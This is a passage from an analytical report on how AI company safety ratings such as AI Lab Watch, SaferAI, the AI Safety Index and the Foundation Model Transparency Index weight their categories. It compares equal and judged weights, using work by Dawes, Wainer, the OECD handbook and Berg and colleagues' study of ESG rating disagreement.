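Multiplying prevents a framework from making up for zero effectiveness with high scores in other categories. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same three numbers. They would have to be exponents, as in the geometric mean, to make one category count for more than another.

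### A profile or a number

A profile, which lists section scores without a total, shows readers what is missing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a proposal for scoring countries' AI rules, recommends starting any comparison with the category results, because two countries can have the same total but different strengths. The framework still reports a total as a summary.

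Readers who get only the profiles lose the ranking, which is most of the reason newspapers cover these ratings. One Atlas model seldom matches or beats another on every section, so these readers would usually have to decide for themselves which sections matter more. Some would do that better than the rater, since they know what they need the information for. Others would count the sections, giving each equal weight, as Alaga and colleagues fear.

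People who see more than one view of the scores may still not understand how the views differ. In the survey of the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, 17 of 21 volunteers said they could tell whether they were looking at the mean or the worst case, but they were less confident about how that choice affects the rankings.

For system cards, a reasonable compromise is to keep the weighted average, set a minimum for the safety sections alone, and print the lowest safety score next to the total. Qwen3-Max would then appear as "61, safety evaluation 16%, below minimum". Alibaba would still get credit for describing its model well, and a reader in a hurry would see that most of the safety tests are missing.

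## Equal weights or judged weights: the arguments and the evidence

A rater who sets a minimum for the safety sections still has to decide how much each section counts towards the total. The four main ratings use equal weights, judged weights or a mixture of the two, and each choice is defensible.

### The case for equal weights

People who favor equal weights usually point out that there is no agreed ranking of what matters in a safety report. Without one, any other weights reflect the opinions of whoever chose them, and a rater with a favorite company could choose weights that favor that company. Equal weights are also easy to check, and research on prediction has found that they predict nearly as well as weights fitted to data.

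The lack of agreement is only partial. Experts could argue for a long time about whether tests for biological weapons matter more than tests for deception, but they would quickly agree that both matter more than the developer's name, which has its own subsection in the Atlas. That is enough to reject equal weights for some items, even if it doesn't settle the exact figures. Complete ignorance about what matters wouldn't justify equal weights either, because the result depends on which level gets them. Safety evaluation is worth 12.5% if the Atlas's eight sections are weighted equally and 25% if its 36 subsections are.

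Equal weights remove one opportunity for bias. In the OECD's Better Life Index, 19 of the 36 countries could come first under some set of weights, so a rater who has already seen the scores could often choose weights that put a favorite first. But a rater using equal weights can still pick a winner by choosing which items to include. Publishing the items and weights before scoring anyone would protect against both kinds of bias, and it works just as well with judged weights.

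Equal weights make a score easiest to check, because readers only have to count points. But this is a weaker argument for them than it looks, since anyone with a spreadsheet can also check SaferAI's totals, which use published weights. Only private weights, like those in the AI Safety Index, prevent readers from checking a total.

### Wainer, Dawes and the missing outcome

The claim about prediction comes from statistics and psychology. Suppose a university wants to predict how well applicants will do from their test scores and earlier grades. A statistician can fit the weights to past students' records, choosing those that would have best predicted the students' results. Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that replacing fitted weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly, as long as the predictors are on the same scale and a higher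 value on each predicts a better result. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described several cases in which equal weights predicted new results better than both fitted weights and experts' own forecasts.

One reason is that fitted weights pick up accidents in the data, especially when there are few cases. Another is that totals come out much the same under different weights when the predictors are correlated. Suppose n sections have equally spread scores and every pair of sections correlates at ρ. The correlation between the equal-weight total and the total under weights w₁ to wₙ is then

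r = √[ (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ) / (S + (1 − S)ρ) ], where S = w₁² + … + wₙ²

AI Lab Watch has seven categories with weights from 27% down to 6%, and the sum of the squared weights, S, is 0.175. If the category scores were uncorrelated, its totals would correlate at 0.90 with equally weighted totals. If every pair of categories correlated at 0.5, the correlation between the totals would be 0.99.

This part of the finding doesn't depend on having an outcome to measure against, so it applies to safety ratings too. It helps explain why the domain weights hardly affect the AI Safety Index, where the same companies do well in nearly every domain. Companies with close scores can still switch order when the weights change, even if their totals hardly move.

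Dawes's results on accuracy are not evidence for equal weights in safety ratings, though equal weights may still be a sensible choice. Dawes could show that equal weights worked because he could compare the predictions with what happened. Nobody has a record of how much harm each developer's models went on to do, and a developer can describe its tests well and still release a dangerous model. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) describes a similar difference in finance. Credit ratings estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and the ratings of different agencies correlate at 0.99. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record have no such outcome to estimate, and in the paper's sample they correlate at only 0.54 on average.

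Dawes also concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at but much worse at combining it in their heads. This may be more relevant, because the AI Safety Index's reviewers combine evidence this way each time they grade a domain. His evidence came from forecasts, so it doesn't prove that their grades are wrong. The Future of Life Institute could test whether his conclusion applies to grading by having a few reviewers also grade each indicator and comparing those grades with the domain grades.

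### The case for judged weights

The main argument for judged weights is that some omissions matter more than others. Under equal weights, a developer that leaves out energy use loses as much as one that leaves out tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons. The argument is hard to dispute, but choosing the numbers is difficult. Within its criteria on risk-modeling methods, SaferAI gives 70% to a precise definition and 15% to the use of red-teaming findings. Another careful rater might choose 50% and 25%. Raters can be sure that one item matters more than another without having a reason to prefer 70% to 60%, so they should also state what range of weights they would accept and whether the ranking changes within it.

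Equal weights also depend on judgment, since a subject gains weight whenever a rater splits one of its questions in two. Grouping items into sections with fixed weights prevents this, but then the rater has to choose the sections.

Supporters of equal weights can accept that equal weighting isn't neutral and still reply, correctly, that this gives no reason to prefer any particular set of judged weights. But then they also need to give reasons for using equal weights.

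Equal and judged weights can both misstate what items are worth in combination. Two items may be worth less together than the sum of their separate values because they partly measure the same thing, or more because each is of little use alone, as might be true of a jailbreak test and an outside review of that test. Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, allow for this by giving weights to pairs of items as well as to single ones. This requires far more weights than a simple average, so they infer the weights from experts' comparisons instead of asking for each one.

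### AI Lab Watch: one person's weights

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described his site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". Its scorecard, which he rebuilt in May 2025, scores AI companies in seven categories on what they have publicly done to reduce extreme risks, so it covers much more than safety reports. Stein-Perlman weights the criteria and the categories by how important they currently are for safety and by how much signal they give. He calls the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers.

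| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 |
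| Planning | 6% | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Published total** | | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| **Equal category weights** | | 25.6 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

*Scores as of July 2025; the last row is own calculation. Microsoft (3%) and DeepSeek (1%) are left out.*

Equal weights would keep the top three companies in the same order and tie Meta with xAI. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in every category, so no choice of category weights could put OpenAI ahead. OpenAI would pass Google DeepMind if risk information sharing counted for more than about 23% of the total.

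Scheming risk prevention has the second-largest weight, but it can separate two companies' totals by only 1.3 points because every company scores between 2 and 8 on it. Safety research has two-thirds as much weight and can separate them by 9.5 points. The large weight Stein-Perlman gives to scheming therefore mostly lowers every company's total.

His weights also combine a subject's importance with how well public information can measure it. Comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* suggest why. A reader objected to the site's security scores because Google, with its long experience, seemed to protect its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said the quality of security was hard to capture with objective criteria based on public information. Giving a badly measured subject less weight makes the total more reliable, but readers can no longer tell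 from the weight how important he thinks the subject is.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a mass of prose.

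Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered this good question. Stein-Perlman's defense works for the category scores, which readers can use to find the details behind them, but less well for the overall 27%, which combines subjects as different as published research and protection against spies.

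Stein-Perlman also thought a more widely accepted scorecard would need criteria that more people agree with, less focus on existential risk, backing from a credible organization, and scoring by recognized experts who follow a set process. The AI Safety Index now has the organization and the experts, though its reviewers' weights are less open than his. In September 2025 he announced that he was no longer maintaining his site, though he might return to it or hand it on, so its scores describe the companies as they were in 2025.

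### Ways to set weights in the open

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to combining indicators into one score. It treats all weights as value judgments, whatever method produces them, and warns that equal weights can hide the lack of any basis for weighting. A good method can show whose judgment the weights reflect.

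The simplest method is to give each of several experts 100 points to divide among the sections and then average the results. According to the handbook, this works for up to about ten or twelve items, because it is too hard to keep more than that in mind. Experts could divide points among SaferAI's four dimensions and then among the groups within each, but not among all 65 criteria at once.

An average can hide what the experts think. Suppose three experts weight the sections of the two imaginary system cards from earlier:

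| Expert | Model description | Tests | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 40 | 40 | Birch leads by 5 |
| Second | 24 | 38 | 38 | Birch leads by 2 |
| Third | 56 | 22 | 22 | Alder leads by 22 |
| Average | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Alder leads by 5 |

Two of the three experts would put Birch first, but the average of all three experts' weights puts Alder first. The averaged weights also happen to be equal, which none of the experts chose. A rater who uses this method should publish each expert's points and the resulting ranking, with or without the experts' names.

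Corrente and colleagues describe other ways to derive weights from people's judgments. In pairwise comparison, experts say how much more important one subject is than another. If tests matter twice as much as safeguards, and safeguards twice as much as model description, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. An expert who then says that tests matter three times as much as model description has contradicted the first two answers, and the rater can ask again. In conjoint analysis, people judge whole cases, such as pairs of system cards with different gaps, and the analyst works out which weights would explain their choices. Judging whole cases is probably closer to how people think about reports, but it takes many comparisons.

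In their study of national innovation, they also collect preferences separately from universities, industry and government, and report how the countries rank under each group's preferences. A safety rating could do the same with regulators, independent researchers and developers, so that readers could see whether the developers' priorities change which companies rank highest.

Statistical methods set the weights from the scores, without asking people to judge the items. Principal component analysis gives more weight to items that vary together across the companies. This suits a rating whose items all measure one underlying quality, but the weights don't depend on how important each item is. For example, all twelve companies score 0 on SaferAI's criterion about not interfering with the findings of evaluations, so this method would give that criterion no weight.

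A rater can also let readers choose the weights, as the Better Life Index does. After AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, a reader asked for a way to try other weights, and Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet that people could copy. This is honest and takes little work, and more raters should do it. But most readers will never change the default, and journalists need one ranking to report, so the rater's own weights still matter most.

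### A published test: the Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI rates 135 countries, not AI companies, on how they govern AI. It is useful here because its makers published a test of their weights. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives government policy 60% of the total, the work of civil society groups 10%, and conditions such as the rule of law 30%.

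These weights date from the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points according to relevance and the quality of the data. Civil society gets only 10%, partly because evidence about it varies widely between countries, and the team hopes to raise the figure when the data improve. As on AI Lab Watch, each weight reflects both importance and measurability.

In this index too, equal weights within each subject make an indicator count for less when its subject has more indicators. The index has two policy indicators on inclusion and diversity and five on ethics and sustainability, so gender equality counts for 6% of the total before penalties and human oversight of AI for 2.4%. A statistical check suggested lowering the weight of an indicator on fairness, because it closely followed the score of its whole section, and raising the weight of one on environmental impact. The team kept equal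 weights because they are simpler and easier to explain.

Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two of these use every combination of seven ways of putting the indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights (published, equal, and random within limits) and two kinds of average (ordinary and geometric). The other five combine countries' ranks or head-to-head results instead of their scores.

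Changing the scale affected countries' ranks least. Random weights changed them more, and equal weights more still, because the published weights are so unequal. The two methods that changed ranks most were comparing countries pair by pair on the three pillars, ignoring the size of the gaps, and using the geometric mean, especially with equal weights. Many countries have zeros on some indicators, which lowered their ranks even though the team added 50 points to every pillar score to soften the effect.

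Some countries moved a long way:

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5–13 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China's published rank is close to the best in its range, and South Africa's is close to the worst in its own. Ranks were steadier at the top and bottom of the table than in the middle.

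The ranges understate how much a country's rank depends on the method. Adeleke and colleagues calculated them from 15 of the 47 versions, all with ordinary averages, and also dropped each country's highest and lowest rank, so the versions that moved countries most are missing. The team's defense is that the 15 are consistent with the index's own method, which is reasonable for readers who accept that method but does not help those who doubt it. Even among the ordinary-average versions with straight-line scales, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places.

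### How much weights explain when ratings disagree

The next table shows how five ratings order the same developers.

| Rating | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| SaferAI, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
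| AI Transparency Atlas, April 2026 | xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta |

*For the Atlas, the best of the models on the first page of its list; none is Anthropic's.*

Four of the five ratings agree on first and last place and differ only in the middle, while the Atlas ranks xAI first. Different weights may explain the disagreement, but two ratings can also differ because they cover different subjects or score the same subject differently.

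Berg and colleagues measured these three causes for six ESG ratings of 924 companies. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and averaged each rater's scores within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's published totals, with an accuracy of 79% to 99%. Differences in scoring the same subject contributed 56% of the disagreement between raters, differences in coverage 38%, and differences in weights only 6%.

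A simplified version of the split works for any two raters, 1 and 2, whose weights are public. For a section that both cover, the difference it makes to a company's total is

w₁s₁ − w₂s₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(s₁ − s₂) + ½(s₁ + s₂)(w₁ − w₂)

The first term is the effect of scoring, and the second is the effect of weights. Coverage also has an effect, because a section that only one rater covers contributes its whole weight times its score. Suppose the first rater gives a company 50 for tests and 40 for safeguards, weighted 60% and 40%, and the second gives it 70 and 40, weighted 40% and 60%. The totals are 46 and 52. The difference in scoring raises the second rater's total by 10 points relative to the first's, and the difference in weights lowers it by 4.

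The 6% figure depends on how one separates weights from coverage. In an earlier draft under the same title, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2019) point out that leaving a subject out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. On that view, coverage and weights together explain 44% of the disagreement, and choosing what to include is a rater's most important weighting decision. Even if all the raters used the same list and weights, more than half the disagreement would remain.

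Nothing guarantees the same proportions for AI ratings. But the main disagreements in the table can be traced to one cause or another.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind swap ranks mostly because the ratings cover different topics. Stanford's index gives Google points for disclosures about training data and computing, and AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind points for safety research and planning. If AI Lab Watch counted only risk assessment and risk information sharing, with their published relative weights, OpenAI would lead by 32 to 25. OpenAI also leads on Stanford's questions about evaluation and risk.

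Meta and Google DeepMind are less than a point apart in SaferAI's rating, which covers only frameworks. AI Lab Watch puts them 16 points apart, largely because it also counts risk assessment, where Google DeepMind has 29% and Meta 1%. The AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind's framework a better grade than Meta's, but its reviewers use SaferAI's four headings, so coverage can't explain the better grade. Different weights could explain it, because weighting safeguards and monitoring somewhat more heavily would put Google DeepMind ahead on the scores that Stelling and colleagues published. The reviewers also had newer evidence and looked beyond the text of the frameworks, so it is impossible to say which of these made the difference.

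The effect of scoring is clearest for xAI, because the Atlas and Stanford's index both rated Grok 3. Grok 3 has at least 40% in every section of the Atlas, while xAI has at most 22% in any of the three domains of Stanford's index. No choice of weights could therefore bring the Atlas total below 40% or the Stanford total above 22%. The two ratings use different questions, but much of the gap must come from how easily they give credit. xAI's F in the AI Safety Index has more to do with what that rating covers, since it also counts harm done by xAI's chatbot.

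Ratings also differ in how they treat missing evidence. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* rates how much influence AI developers give the people affected by their systems, using four equally weighted sections. Mushkani calculates one score that counts missing evidence as zero and another that averages only the items with evidence. A developer that has evidence for half the items and averages 80% on them would get 40% on the first score and 80% on the second. He recommends the first for safety-critical decisions, which is sensible because a developer could raise the second by not disclosing its weaknesses. His pilot results use the second score and put OpenAI first with 0.32, ahead of Anthropic with 0.20, and Mistral level with Google DeepMind. This order is tentative because evidence was available for only about 15% to 40% of the items.

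Berg and colleagues also found that when a rater gave a company a high score in one category, that rater tended to give it high scores in others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The same pattern, a halo effect, could be present in the AI Safety Index.

Their main analysis compares ratings from a single year, which avoids disagreement caused by timing. The AI ratings in the table span about a year, during which companies released new models and rewrote their frameworks, so timing is another cause of disagreement among the ratings.

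Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that ESG raters should agree on one list of items and one set of weights, because a single standard would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage anyone from improving it. Raters of AI companies can share their item scores without agreeing on weights, as SaferAI and Stanford's team already do, so a reader can apply different weights to either rating.
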